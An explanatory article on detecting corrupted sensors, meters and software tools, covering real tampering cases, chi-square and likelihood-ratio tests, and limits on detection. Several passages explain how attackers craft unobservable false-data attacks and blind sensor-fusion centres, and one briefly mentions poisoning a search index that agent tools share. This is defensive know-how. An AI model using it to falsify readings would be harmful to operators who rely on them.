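# Detecting a small number of corrupted sensors or tools in AI systems

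## What the detector has to decide

AI systems often use many instruments to learn about one state of the world. A car's driving software combines radar, lidar and satellite positioning. Grid-control software reads hundreds of meters, and a language-model agent may put the same question to several software tools. Corruption detection is the statistical problem of deciding whether any of the instruments' outputs are false, using only those outputs. Most of the theory comes from control engineering, power systems and signal processing, where operators collect more measurements than they need and use the extra ones as a check.

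A *component* is one sensor, meter or tool whose output the system uses. Its *corruption* is the difference between what it reports and what it would have reported without tampering, so an untouched component has corruption zero. A *sparse attack* alters a small fraction of the components. The defender has a chance of detecting such an attack because the untouched components still agree with one another, up to noise, and a false reading must be consistent with them to go unnoticed.

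### False readings in practice

An automated air-quality station in the Chang'an district of Xi'an, China, sent its data every hour to a national centre for live publication. It was one of the city's 13 state-controlled stations, according to the summary of the court case (Guiding Case No. 104) on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law. Between 5 February and 6 March 2016, the head of the district's monitoring unit stuffed the sampling devices with cotton padding 12 times. Caixin Global's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi'an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) recounts from trial documents that three subordinates, on his instructions, did much the same another 12 times.

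Caixin Global's *Seven Imprisoned for Stuffing Cotton Into Air Pollution Monitors to Skew Readings* (2017) reports that the culprits also used a password they had obtained to alter data through computers connected to the environment ministry's servers. The head of environmental protection in a second Xi'an district was convicted the same day over cotton in the monitoring equipment there. Two groups of officials under similar pressure to lower pollution readings had used the same trick in the same month, so several components can go wrong together without a common plan.

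The usual example of a compromised software tool is Stuxnet, malware that targeted Siemens industrial controllers. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), an analysis from the security company Symantec, describes how it worked. Engineers program and inspect these controllers through a Windows package called Step 7, and Stuxnet replaced one of the package's library files with its own version. When an engineer viewed the code on an infected controller, the replacement file removed the malicious blocks from what Step 7 displayed. An engineer who relied on Step 7 alone had nothing to compare that display with, and an AI agent that sees a database through a single tool is in the same position.

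### Faults and attacks

On 15 April 2026, the temperature reading at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport jumped from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, after the day had begun to cool. Humidity readings plunged at about the same time, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. A similar temperature spike had occurred on 6 April. Users of Polymarket, a site that takes bets on future events, won $14,000 on the first spike and $20,000 on the second. France's weather service filed a complaint alleging tampering. Members of a weather forum guessed that someone had used a hairdryer, but *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reported that the cause was still unconfirmed.

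A failing thermometer could in principle have produced the same numbers. Much of the suspicion came from the money: betting on each of the two days was more than double the usual volume. A statistical test on readings can establish that some corruption is probably not zero, and evidence about motive has to come from elsewhere. (Polymarket's own response was to settle its Paris bets on a station at another airport, Le Bourget, which still leaves each bet resting on one station.)

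However, the design of the test depends heavily on whether it must detect faults or attacks. Random faults don't depend on the detector, so an engineer can study past failures and prepare for the common ones. An attacker can choose which components to corrupt, and by how much, based on how the detector works. *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (Fang, Blum and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack on radar, which measures distance by timing an echo. The attacker records the outgoing pulse and plays it back after an extra delay. Each extra microsecond adds about 150 metres to the reported distance, so the attacker controls that distance by choosing the delay. The paper assumes an attacker who can write any value into the attacked sensors and switch to different sensors at every time step, so past failure rates don't help predict the attack.

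Detecting corruption is also a smaller task than *identification*, which means naming the corrupted components. If two thermometers in one room read 18 and 25 degrees, something is wrong, but the readings alone can't show which thermometer is at fault. *Sparse Fault Detection in Linear Systems* (Anguluri, 2026) found in simulations that naming the faulty channel can be harder than detecting the fault. A further task is to recover the true state. Fang and colleagues do this by removing the suspect sensors and estimating from the rest, but recovery does not always require identification. For example, the median of ten thermometers stays reasonable even if any one of them is wildly wrong.

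### The measurement model

One equation covers all of these situations:

z = Hx + a + e

Here z is the list of readings, one per component, and x is the unknown state of the world, which may be one number or several. The matrix H has one row per component and converts the state into what each component would read without corruption or noise. The vector a is the corruption, and e is ordinary measurement noise. If there is no attack, a = 0. In a sparse attack, most entries of a are zero, and the set of positions of the nonzero entries is called the *support* of a.

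For example, suppose a power line splits into two branches and has three meters. The state is the pair of branch flows. The first meter measures one branch, so its row is (1, 0), and the second measures the other, so its row is (0, 1). The third sits before the split and measures the sum, so its row is (1, 1). Three readings of two unknowns allow one check, which is whether the third reading equals the sum of the first two, up to noise. Without the third meter, any pair of readings corresponds to some pair of flows, so no test of the readings can detect a corrupted meter.

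The example from here on is even simpler. Ten thermometers hang in the same room. The state x is the room temperature, H is a column of ten ones, and the noise on each thermometer is independent and Gaussian (bell-shaped) with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The readings are 18.8, 20.9, 20.4, 19.2, 21.3, 19.9, 19.5, 20.7, 19.3 and 23.3.

The defender does not know the true temperature, so a natural first step is to find the value that best fits the readings, assuming no thermometer is corrupted. Least squares chooses the x that minimizes the sum of squared differences between z and Hx. For thermometers in one room, that x is the mean, 20.33. Subtracting it from each reading gives the *residual*.

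| Thermometer | Reading | Residual | Squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 | −1.53 | 2.341 |
| 2 | 20.9 | 0.57 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 19.2 | −1.13 | 1.277 |
| 5 | 21.3 | 0.97 | 0.941 |
| 6 | 19.9 | −0.43 | 0.185 |
| 7 | 19.5 | −0.83 | 0.689 |
| 8 | 20.7 | 0.37 | 0.137 |
| 9 | 19.3 | −1.03 | 1.061 |
| 10 | 23.3 | 2.97 | 8.821 |

Residuals show only part of a corruption because the fit absorbs the rest. If an attacker adds 3 degrees to one of ten thermometers, the mean rises by 0.3. That thermometer's residual then goes up by 2.7, and the other nine residuals each go down by 0.3. The squares of these changes sum to 2.7² + 9 × 0.3² = 8.1, which is nine tenths of the attack's squared size, 3² = 9. Anguluri calls this ratio the visible fraction and derives it for systems that change over time, where the unknown starting state absorbs part of the attack.

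The visible fraction can fall to zero. If the attacker adds 3 degrees to all ten thermometers, the mean rises by 3 and every residual stays the same. Any corruption of the form a = Hc looks like uncorrupted readings of a different true state, x + c, and is called an *unobservable attack*. Adding 3 degrees to only nine thermometers does change the residuals, but exactly as subtracting 3 degrees from the tenth would. We can tell these two cases apart only if we assume that the attacker controls a minority of the components. A later section covers what happens when that assumption fails.

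### False alarms, detections and the likelihood ratio

A test reduces the readings to one number and raises an alarm when that number passes a threshold. Two probabilities describe its performance. The *false-alarm probability* is the chance of an alarm when a = 0. The *detection probability* is the chance of an alarm when a particular corruption is present, so it varies between attacks. A lower threshold raises both. A test that always raises an alarm detects every corruption, so a detection rate is uninformative without a false-alarm rate.

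Suppose the defender knows exactly which corruption to look for, say a = a₁, and wonders only whether it has happened. The right quantity to compute is then the *likelihood ratio*:

L(z) = p(z | a = a₁) / p(z | a = 0)

The likelihood ratio divides the probability density of the observed readings if the attack is present by their density if it is absent. A large ratio means that the attack explains the readings much better. A test that declares an attack when the ratio exceeds a threshold has the lowest probability of missing the attack among all tests whose false-alarm probability is no higher. This result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which *Learning requirements for stealth attacks* (2019) applies to false data in power grids.

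*Data-Injection Attacks* (2021) assumes that the operator knows the attack vector in advance but not whether the attack is under way. This is a generous assumption, which the paper presents as a worst case for the attacker. The result is still useful as an upper bound on how well an operator could detect the attack. *Process Resilience under Optimal Data Injection Attacks* (2025) uses the likelihood ratio test in this way, to measure how stealthy an attack is against the best detection an operator could achieve.

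With Gaussian noise the calculation is short. Write r for the residuals, ã for the part of a₁ that remains after the fit, and σ for the standard deviation of the noise. If each hypothesis gets its own best-fitting state, the logarithm of the ratio is

log L = (ãᵀr − ½‖ã‖²) / σ²

The test depends on the data only through ãᵀr, the sum of each residual multiplied by the matching entry of ã. This sum measures how well the residuals line up with the pattern of the suspected attack.

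For a suspected rise in thermometer ten, the test compares that thermometer's reading with the average of the other nine. The difference has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1/9), or 1.05 degrees, so a limit of 1.73 degrees gives a false-alarm probability of 5%. If corruption adds 3 degrees to thermometer ten's reading, the test detects it about 89% of the time.

If the extra 3 degrees is on thermometer three instead, the average of the nine thermometers other than ten rises by a third of a degree. Thermometer ten then looks slightly cold, and the same test raises an alarm about 2.5% of the time, which is half its false-alarm rate. Raising alarms at random on one day in twenty would work better. The best test for a rise in thermometer three is just as poor at detecting a rise in thermometer ten, and a test for a rise in thermometer ten is nearly useless for detecting a fall in it.

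The lemma gives a best test for each known attack, but those tests differ, so no single test is best for a whole class of attacks. Statisticians call such a class a composite hypothesis, and Anguluri notes that optimal tests usually do not exist for one. The common compromise is the generalised likelihood ratio test, which puts the likelihood of the best-fitting attack in the assumed class into the numerator. Its performance then depends on how large that class is.

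### The chi-square test on the thermometers

The largest possible class contains every corruption of any number of components. For this class, the generalised likelihood ratio reduces to summing the squared residuals, dividing by σ², and raising an alarm if the result is too large. This is the *chi-square test*, which Anguluri describes as the predominant detector for faults and attacks of unknown form.

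If nothing is corrupted, the total follows a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of readings minus the number of unknowns in the state. For the thermometers that is 10 − 1 = 9, so the total for uncorrupted readings averages 9 and exceeds 16.92 only 5% of the time. The squared residuals in the table add up to 15.78, just under that limit, so the test raises no alarm. Uncorrupted thermometers produce a total at least this large about 7% of the time.

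The detector's decision depends on knowing the noise level beforehand. A total of 15.78 on 9 degrees of freedom is about what we would expect from ten uncorrupted thermometers whose noise had a standard deviation of 1.3 degrees instead of 1. Because the chi-square test allows any pattern of corruption, it cannot estimate the noise level from the same readings.

The chi-square test also loses power because it does not target a particular sensor. If one thermometer reads 3 degrees too high, the test at the 5% level detects the fault about 46% of the time, compared with 89% for a test designed to detect a fault in that thermometer. The corruption pushes the residuals in one direction, but the chi-square total includes noise from all nine directions. Anguluri makes the same criticism and adds that the test cannot locate the fault, because the total does not record which component contributed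 to it.

Thermometer ten looks suspicious in the table because it contributes 8.82 of the 15.78 total. It reads 3.3 degrees above the average of the other nine, which is exactly 20.0, and this difference far exceeds the 1.73 limit of the test designed for thermometer ten. But that limit keeps false alarms at 5% only if the defender chose thermometer ten before seeing the readings. If the defender instead picks the highest of ten uncorrupted thermometers after seeing the readings and applies the same limit, the false-alarm probability is roughly 40%. A test designed for few corruptions therefore needs a higher threshold if it chooses which components to suspect from the readings. Whether it still outperforms the chi-square test with that threshold depends on how many corrupted components it must allow for.

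## Deciding how many components an attacker could control

A test for a few corruptions has to allow for a specific number of them, the *attack limit* k, which is the largest number of components the defender assumes the attacker controls. The defender has to set k before choosing a test, based on who can log in to, update or physically reach each component. k can't be determined from the readings, because an attacker who controls six thermometers may alter one today and all six tomorrow.

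*Secure Detection* (Ren and Mo, 2018) treats the number of compromised sensors as a design parameter. Raising it makes the detector more resilient but also more conservative, a tradeoff quantified in the next section. The paper dismisses the assumption of an attacker with unlimited resources as too pessimistic to be useful, since a detector has no data it can rely on if every reading may be false.

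### Shared points of compromise

An attacker can gain control of several components through one break-in. Thermometers with the same firmware have the same flaws, and whoever controls the vendor's update service can change all of them. An attacker can also take over all the components behind one network gateway or under one administrator's password. The defender should therefore count the separate points of compromise, then work out how many components an attacker could control through each.

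Suppose vendor A remotely updates thermometers 1 to 4 and vendor B remotely updates 5 to 7, while 8 to 10 get no remote updates. Thermometers 3 to 8 send their readings through one wireless gateway. All ten readings go to one logging server.

| What the attacker compromises | Thermometers controlled | Number |
|---|---|---|
| One thermometer, in person | Any one | 1 |
| Vendor B's update service | 5–7 | 3 |
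| Vendor A's update service | 1–4 | 4 |
| The gateway | 3–8 | 6 |
| The gateway and vendor A | 1–8 | 8 |
| The logging server | 1–10 | 10 |

A defender who wants to withstand any single break-in except one on the server needs k = 6. Withstanding two break-ins requires k = 8, because the two largest groups have sizes that add up to 10 but share thermometers 3 and 4.

Failure rates for single devices can understate the chance that several are corrupted at once. If each thermometer independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that exactly four are wrong together is about two in a million. But if vendor A's update service has even a 0.1% chance of being compromised, four false thermometers are about 500 times as likely. Likewise, three search tools that query one index count as one point of compromise if the attacker can poison the index.

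### Attacks that leave no trace

Once k is set, the defender can check whether any test could work. Any corruption of the form a = Hc is unobservable, so the answer depends on how few components such an attack needs. Kosut and co-authors worked this out for power-grid meters in 2010, and their proof uses only the measurement model.

The theorem is that if all the meters together determine the state, an unobservable attack on at most k meters exists exactly when removing some set of k meters leaves the state undetermined.

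For one direction, suppose a = Hc is not zero and alters only meters in some set S of size k. Every meter outside S has zero corruption, so its row of H multiplied by c is zero. Those meters would read the same for the state x as for the state x + c, so with S removed, the two states can't be distinguished from the remaining readings.

For the other direction, suppose removing the set S leaves the state undetermined. Then some nonzero change c in the state has no effect on any meter outside S. The attack a = Hc is therefore zero outside S, so the attacker needs to control only the meters in S. It isn't zero everywhere, because the full set of meters would detect the change c. So a is an unobservable attack on at most k meters.

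Any one of the ten thermometers determines the temperature, so an attacker has to corrupt all ten to go undetected. The power line has two unknowns and three meters, one on each branch and one on the sum. Any two meters determine both unknowns, but one meter doesn't. An attacker who controls two meters can raise the first branch reading and the total by the same amount, and the branch readings will still add up to the total.

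"Detectable" here means only that the readings would be inconsistent without noise. With noise, a small inconsistency is easy to miss. Raising nine thermometers by 3 degrees changes the residuals no more than raising one by that amount, so the chi-square test misses the corruption more than half the time, even though the average rises by 2.7 degrees.

Even in a large network, an attack on a few components can be undetectable if it targets a part of the system that few components measure. For example, suppose a village draws 5 MW through a single line from a substation, in a grid with 503 meters. Only three meters depend on how much the village draws: those for its consumption, the flow on the line, and the net power entering the grid at the substation. An attacker can make the operator believe that the village draws 8 MW by adding 3 MW to each of these readings. Power still balances everywhere,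 and the other 500 meters would read the same if the village really drew 8 MW, so the attack stays hidden while corrupting only 0.6% of the meters.

### Naming the corrupted components

Identification has a stricter limit. Suppose two explanations fit the same noiseless readings: the state x with corruption a, and the state x′ with corruption a′, each altering at most k components. Then

Hx + a = Hx′ + a′, which means a − a′ = H(x′ − x)

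The right-hand side has the form of an unobservable attack, and the left-hand side has at most 2k nonzero entries. If every unobservable attack needs more than 2k components, both sides must be zero and the two explanations are the same.

Identification can fail if there is an unobservable attack on 2k or fewer components. The attack's entries can be divided into two sets, each covering at most k components. An attacker who adds the first set to the readings produces the same result as one who subtracts the second set under a different true state. The defender then has two explanations that share no corrupted component, and cannot tell from the readings which is correct.

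If the smallest unobservable attack corrupts d components, the defender can always detect up to d − 1 corruptions and identify up to (d − 1)/2, rounded down.

| System | Smallest unobservable attack, d | Always detectable | Always identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten thermometers in one room | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Power line with three meters | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Grid with the village, if nothing else in it is weaker | 3 | 2 | 1 |

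With ten thermometers, five corruptions can produce a tie. If five read 20 degrees and five read 23, either group could be the false one. If six corrupted thermometers agree, the four honest ones look like the corrupted ones. But the attacker has to coordinate the false readings to get a tie. If five corrupted thermometers read 21, 22, 23, 24 and 25 while the other five all read 20, the only explanation with five corruptions or fewer is that the true temperature is 20.

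The three-meter line doesn't have enough meters to identify which one is corrupted. Suppose the branches read 10 and 6 and the total reads 19. The first branch may really carry 13, the second may carry 9, or the total may be 16. Each explanation requires only one corrupted meter.

The defender's chances depend on which break-ins are possible. Compromising vendor A gives the attacker four thermometers, which is within both limits. Compromising the gateway gives six, so the defender may still detect the attack but may blame the wrong thermometers. Compromising the logging server gives all ten, and then no test on the readings can detect the attack.

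### Systems that change over time

Most real systems take many readings while the state changes. In control theory, a system is *observable* if its sensors' outputs over time determine its state. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) uses a stronger property called sparse observability. A system is s-sparse observable if it stays observable when any s sensors are removed.

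The same limits apply here. Detecting every attack on up to k sensors requires k-sparse observability, by the same removal argument as before. Without noise, 2k-sparse observability is necessary and sufficient to recover the exact state despite k corrupted sensors. Mishra and colleagues relate the two conditions to error-correcting codes. If any two valid words in a code differ in at least d places, the code can detect d − 1 errors and correct half as many.

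Using past readings can increase the number of corruptions a defender can detect and correct. For example, suppose a cart moves along a track at constant speed, with three sensors for its position and two for its speed. In a single snapshot, an attacker who corrupts both speed sensors can report any speed without being detected. Over several readings, the defender can also calculate the speed from the positions and detect a false one. To avoid detection, the attacker must now corrupt all three position sensors, for instance by adding 50 metres to each reading. The system is 2-sparse observable, so the defender can detect any two corruptions and correct any one.

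The gain depends on two assumptions. The defender must know how the state changes, since a cart that can change speed abruptly offers less of a check. The corrupted set must also stay the same over time. Ren and Mo defend the second assumption by pointing out that an attacker who moved to new sensors would abandon ones already under control. This is reasonable when break-ins are difficult, but an attacker who controls the gateway can change targets with no extra effort. These theorems don't cover the radar attacker of Fang and colleagues, who switches sensors at every time step, unless k counts every sensor the attacker could ever use.

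Noise weakens the guarantees here too. Mishra and colleagues give an example in which an attacker controls one of three sensors that measure the same drifting quantity. Without noise, the defender can follow two sensors that agree exactly, but noise makes all three differ, so the defender has to compare pairs over a long enough window to find one that is consistent.

An operator who has no model of the system cannot derive the attack limit or sparse observability from a description of it. *Detection and Identification of Sensor Attacks Using Data* (Shinohara, Johansson and Sandberg, 2025) studies an operator who has only recorded inputs and outputs, some of which may be false. In one version, the operator still has to know the maximum number of attacked sensors and how sparse observable the system is. In the other, the operator instead knows that the data from a certain period are clean.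 If that period is long enough, the method can find attacks even when every reading outside it is corrupted. The paper's model has no measurement noise, so in practice the clean period would have to be longer or the attack larger.

### Finding the smallest hidden attack

A defender who knows H can quickly find an upper limit on d. Faking a change in a single state variable is an unobservable attack that alters every meter depending on that variable, so d is at most the number of meters that depend on the least-measured variable.

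The exact value of d is harder to compute. A group of 500 meters has about 21 million sets of three, which a computer can check, but about 21 trillion sets of six. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time.

A system's physical structure sometimes makes it tractable to find the smallest attack that its sensors cannot detect. In *Minimum Sparsity of Unobservable Power Network Attacks*, Zhao, Goldsmith and Poor (2016) consider an attacker who changes actual generation and consumption at some buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. The operator monitors the grid with phasor measurement units, which measure the voltage at a bus and its timing. For almost all values of the line parameters, the smallest attack these devices cannot detect involves κ + 1 buses, where κ is roughly the number of buses one must remove to cut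 off some unmonitored part of the grid from all the monitors. The attacker changes the power at one bus inside that part and uses the κ buses on its edge to cancel the effect on everything outside.

For the village, κ is 1 because removing the substation cuts the village off. If the village has no monitor, an attacker who raises its consumption and the substation's generation by 3 MW each changes nothing that the monitors measure.

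The method finds all the smallest attacks in polynomial time. Zhao and colleagues ran it on standard test grids of 30 to 300 buses and on models of the Polish grid with up to 3,012 buses. The largest potential impact of these smallest attacks fell quickly as they added monitors in well-chosen places. However, the result does not give a safe k for corrupted meters, because the paper assumes the monitors are secure and counts the buses where the attacker changes real power. For false meter readings, the problem remains hard in general, though solutions are known for special cases.

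### When sensors send only their decisions

In some systems, each sensor uses its own measurements to decide whether, say, an intruder is present, and sends only a yes or a no to a *fusion centre*, the program that combines the reports. Researchers call sensors that send false reports Byzantine. The limit on Byzantine sensors is usually given as a fraction of all the sensors, and the standard figure is one half.

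Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2014), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, prove it in a few lines. An honest sensor says yes with probability P_d if there is an intruder and P_f if there isn't. A fraction α of the sensors are corrupted. A corrupted sensor makes its own honest decision first, then changes a no to a yes with probability P₁₀ and a yes to a no with probability P₀₁. For a sensor picked at random,

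P(yes | intruder) − P(yes | no intruder) = (P_d − P_f) × (1 − α(P₁₀ + P₀₁))

The fusion centre gets no information from the sensors if this difference is zero, which happens when α = 1/(P₁₀ + P₀₁). The attacker needs the fewest sensors when those sensors always report the opposite of what they detect, because both probabilities are then 1 and α is one half.

The reports lose most of their value well before that point. Suppose honest sensors report yes 60% of the time when there is an intruder and 40% of the time when there isn't. If 40% of the sensors always report the opposite of what they detect, the overall rates of yes reports become 52% and 48%. The gap is a fifth of what it was, so the centre needs roughly 25 times as many reports for the same reliability.

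If an attacker controls more than half the sensors, making them always report falsely is a mistake. When 80% of sensors do this, a report of an intruder becomes evidence that there is none, and a centre that knows the attack can reverse the reports. To make the reports worthless, the attacker has to let the corrupted sensors report correctly some of the time, for example by flipping each of their decisions with probability 62.5%.

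An attacker can need fewer sensors if the corrupted ones collude. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) gives the blinding fraction as 50% in general, at least for large networks, but the proof above assumes that each corrupted sensor acts only on its own unreliable decision. Suppose instead that the corrupted sensors pool their observations, and that this reveals whether there is an intruder. Let 100 of 600 sensors be corrupted, with the honest ones behaving as before. With an intruder, about 300 of the 500 honest sensors report yes and all 100 corrupted ones report no. Without an intruder, about 200 honest sensors and all 100 corrupted ones report yes. The centre receives about 300 yeses in either case, so corrupting a sixth of the sensors is enough to blind it.

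The centre can make up some of this loss by keeping a record of each sensor's reports. If the true answer stays the same over many reports, each honest sensor will report yes about 60% of the time when that answer is yes, and about 40% when it is no. The centre can then classify each sensor by its record and take the majority, so the attacker once again needs to control half of the sensors. This works only if the corrupted set stays fixed, as it does in Ren and Mo's model.

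An attacker can need fewer sensors when they report numbers instead of yes-or-no votes, because a false vote cancels at most one honest vote, while a false number can shift an average by any amount. *Consensus based Detection in the Presence of Data Falsification Attacks* (2015) finds that fewer than half of the nodes are enough to blind a network that combines numerical values in a weighted sum. In its simplest case, the required fraction is inversely proportional to the average size of the falsification, so falsifications five times larger require a fifth as many nodes. This weakness is specific to sums, since very large false values would stand out to a centre that looked at individual reports.

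A larger set of possible reports appears to help the defender. The abstract of *Distributed Inference with M-Ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* describes a tremendous gain in security as the number of symbols grows. The attack model in *Distributed Quantized Detection of Sparse Signals Under Byzantine Attacks* (Quan, Han and colleagues, 2023) shows why. In that model, a corrupted sensor replaces its symbol with one chosen at random from the others. With M symbols, the network's reports become worthless only when a fraction (M − 1)/M of them are false, which is one half for two symbols and three quarters for four.

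I would not raise k on the strength of that result.

The random replacement wastes much of the attacker's power. If the four symbols are levels placed symmetrically between the two possible states, a corrupted sensor can instead reverse the scale, sending the highest level for the lowest and so on. Corrupting half of the sensors is then enough again.

Quan and colleagues also tried to measure the attack from the reports themselves. Their simulations showed that two standard detectors designed for networks without corrupted sensors were very vulnerable, even when corrupted sensors sent false reports only occasionally. To address this, they picked some sensors at random as references and set their decision thresholds so low or so high that an uncorrupted sensor would almost always send the same known symbol. Any other symbol from a reference sensor is then probably false. With 100 reference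 sensors and a true rate of 10% false reports, the estimated rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

The estimated rate is the fraction of sensors that are corrupted multiplied by how often those sensors give false reports, so a rate of 10% could mean that 10% of the sensors always give false reports or that 20% do so half the time. The rate also describes past behaviour, and corrupted sensors that detect when they are being used as references can report correctly at those times. The estimate can improve a detector, but the limit on what an attacker could do in future still has to come from analysing what the attacker can access.

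### What each family of tests assumes

An upper bound on the number of corruptions is often enough. Kailkhura and colleagues note that if the fusion centre designs its test for a certain fraction of corrupted sensors and the true fraction is smaller, its performance still improves at least as fast as guaranteed when sensors are added. This guarantee does not apply if the bound, k, is set too low. The table lists the main families of methods, including several that later sections explain.

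| Method | What it assumes about k | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio test for one known attack | Nothing separate, since the attack vector is given | The exact attack vector |
| Chi-square test | Nothing | The noise level, and an attack that is not unobservable |
| Generalised likelihood ratio test with an attack limit | An upper bound k, fixed in advance | No unobservable attack on k or fewer components |
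| Lasso (least squares with a penalty on the total absolute corruption) | No exact k, but few corruptions | A penalty weight suited to the noise |
| Search for a consistent subset of sensors, as in Mishra and colleagues | An upper bound k | A model of the system, a fixed corrupted set, and 2k-sparse observability for exact noiseless recovery |
| Tests on recorded data, as in Shinohara and colleagues | A known maximum, or none if a long enough period is clean | Noiseless data and a fixed corrupted set |
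| Repeated yes-or-no detection, as in Ren and Mo | A number chosen as a design parameter | A fixed corrupted set and many readings |
| Fusion of one-bit decisions, as in Kailkhura and colleagues | A fraction, or an upper bound on it, below one half | Corrupted sensors that act independently |
| Fusion with reference sensors, as in Quan and colleagues | None in the basic version; a known fraction in the enhanced one | Reference sensors that are corrupted as often as the rest |
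| Comparison with trusted components | Can allow a corrupted majority | Components that the attacker cannot alter |

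## Likelihood-ratio tests with an assumed attack limit

Once the defender has chosen an attack limit k, the generalised likelihood ratio test (GLRT) searches for the corruption of at most k components that best explains the readings. A larger k allows more candidate attacks, which makes it more likely that one of them fits ordinary noise. The main difficulty is deciding how much better the best candidate must fit the readings than no corruption does before the test reports an attack.

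### Building the statistic

The first step removes the unknown state. Define the matrix

P = I − H(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ

and multiply the readings by it. The result, r = Pz, is the residual. Because PH = 0, the true state cancels and r = P(a + e), which contains only corruption and noise. For the thermometers, multiplying by P just subtracts the mean. Anguluri proves that the GLRT loses nothing in this step. If the noise level is known, the ratio computed from the residuals equals the ratio computed from the raw readings.

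The second step takes one set of suspects, S, and finds the state x and the corruption a that minimize ‖z − Hx − a‖², where a can be nonzero only for the components in S. Those entries of a can take any value, so for any x they can reduce the suspects' squared error to zero. Fitting the best corruption to S is therefore the same as leaving S out and fitting x to the other components by least squares.

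With Gaussian noise of known standard deviation σ, this gives

2 log L(S) = [R(all) − R(without S)] / σ²

where R is the total squared residual after fitting the state. So the statistic for S is the drop in squared residual when the defender leaves S out. There is no need to refit for every S, because the same number equals r_Sᵀ(P_SS)⁻¹r_S / σ², where r_S holds the residuals of the suspects and P_SS is the block of P that belongs to them. The inverse exists exactly when no unobservable attack fits inside S, which is the condition from the previous section.

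The third step is to repeat this for every possible S and keep the largest drop:

T_k = the maximum of 2 log L(S) over all sets S of k components

Smaller sets don't need separate checks, since adding a suspect never makes the fit worse. The last step compares T_k with a threshold.

### One suspect at a time

For a single suspect i, the drop is r_i²/(σ²P_ii). Its square root, |r_i|/(σ√P_ii), is the *normalised residual*, and power engineers have long used the largest of these to look for bad meter readings. *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* (2010) explains that each normalised residual follows a standard normal distribution if there are no bad data, and that the operator sets the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate. Kekatos and Giannakis (2012) show in *Distributed Robust Power System State Estimation* that the best fit with one corruption always identifies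 the same meter as this *largest-normalised-residual test*, so the classical test is the GLRT with k = 1.

P_ii is the visible fraction of a corruption in component i alone, so dividing by √P_ii corrects for what the fit absorbs. It is 0.9 for each thermometer but only 1/3 for each of the three meters on the power line. Suppose again that the branches read 10 and 6 while the total reads 19. Least squares spreads the discrepancy of 3 evenly, so each residual has size 1 and each normalised residual has size 1.73. The test may detect that something is wrong, but it cannot identify the faulty meter because all three normalised residuals are the same size. If a meter's reading cannot be checked against the others, P_ii = 0 and the residual is zero whatever the meter reads, so the test has to skip it.

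Thermometer ten has a residual of 2.97, so its normalised residual is 2.97/√0.9 = 3.13, and the square of that is 9.80. Leaving the thermometer out gives the same answer. The other nine average 20.0 and have a total squared residual of 5.98, which is 9.80 less than the original 15.78. No other thermometer gives a larger drop, so T₁ = 9.80.

With ten candidates, allowing each a false-alarm probability of 0.5% is a simple way to keep the overall probability below 5%. The limit on the drop is then 7.88, or 2.81 for the normalised residual. T₁ exceeds this limit, so the test raises an alarm. The chi-square test raised no alarm on the same readings because its statistic, 15.78, was below its limit of 16.92. The only difference between the tests is that this one assumes at most one thermometer is corrupted.

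If one thermometer reads 3 degrees too high, the k = 1 test detects it about 54% of the time, against 46% for the chi-square test. At 4 degrees, the rates are about 85% and 76%. These gains are modest. A test designed for an error in that particular thermometer and direction would detect the 3-degree error 89% of the time. The gain grows with the number of directions in which the readings can disagree, which is only nine for the thermometers. In one of Anguluri's simulations, with 99 directions and a single fault halfway through the record, the chi-square test needed a fault about 1.8 times as large (about 5 decibels more signal).

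### Raising the limit

Now suppose that two thermometers may be corrupted. The best pair to leave out is thermometers ten and five, which gives T₂ = 11.70. Thermometers ten and one have the two largest residuals, but leaving out thermometer ten lowers the mean to 20.0, and thermometer five, at 21.3, is then farther from the mean than thermometer one, at 18.8.

There are 45 pairs, so the test for each pair may have a false-alarm probability of 0.05/45. For a pair chosen in advance, the drop follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, so the limit is 13.60. The test no longer raises an alarm, because the second suspect improved the fit by only 1.9 while the limit rose by 5.7.

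| Attack limit k | Sets to check | Best set | T_k | Limit from dividing up the 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.80 | 7.88 |
| 2 | 45 | 5, 10 | 11.70 | 13.60 |
| 3 | 120 | 2, 5, 10 | 12.99 | 18.11 |
| 4 | 210 | 2, 5, 8, 10 | 14.19 | 21.62 |
| 9 | 10, all tied | any nine | 15.78 | 16.92, without dividing |

The limit of 13.60 is too strict, though. Nine of the 45 pairs contain thermometer ten, so when its noise happens to be large, all nine drops are large together. Dividing up the 5% counts these as nine separate chances of a false alarm. The true 5% limit, which a simulation would find, is about 11.5. T₂ just exceeds that, so with a better threshold the alarm comes back. (For k = 1 there is little overlap, and the true limit is about 7.8.)

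The limits for k = 3 and k = 4 are higher than necessary. A drop can't be larger than the total squared residual, and for uncorrupted thermometers that total exceeds 16.92 only 5% of the time. A limit of 16.92 therefore gives false alarms at most 5% of the time for every k, and the defender can use either 16.92 or the original limit for that k, whichever is lower.

At k = 9 only one thermometer is left, and a single reading always fits perfectly. The drop then equals the whole squared residual, so the GLRT is the same as the chi-square test. This happens once k reaches the number of components minus the number of unknowns in the state. For the three meters on the power line, that number is 1, so the two tests are identical from k = 1.

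The advantage of the restricted test can disappear long before that. If two of the ten thermometers both read 3 degrees too high, the chi-square test detects it about 76% of the time. The k = 2 test detects it roughly 60% of the time with the limit of 13.60, and a little over 70% with the true limit. With so few thermometers, the restriction excludes little noise, and the search over 45 pairs cancels the benefit.

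### Testing only the sets an attacker could control

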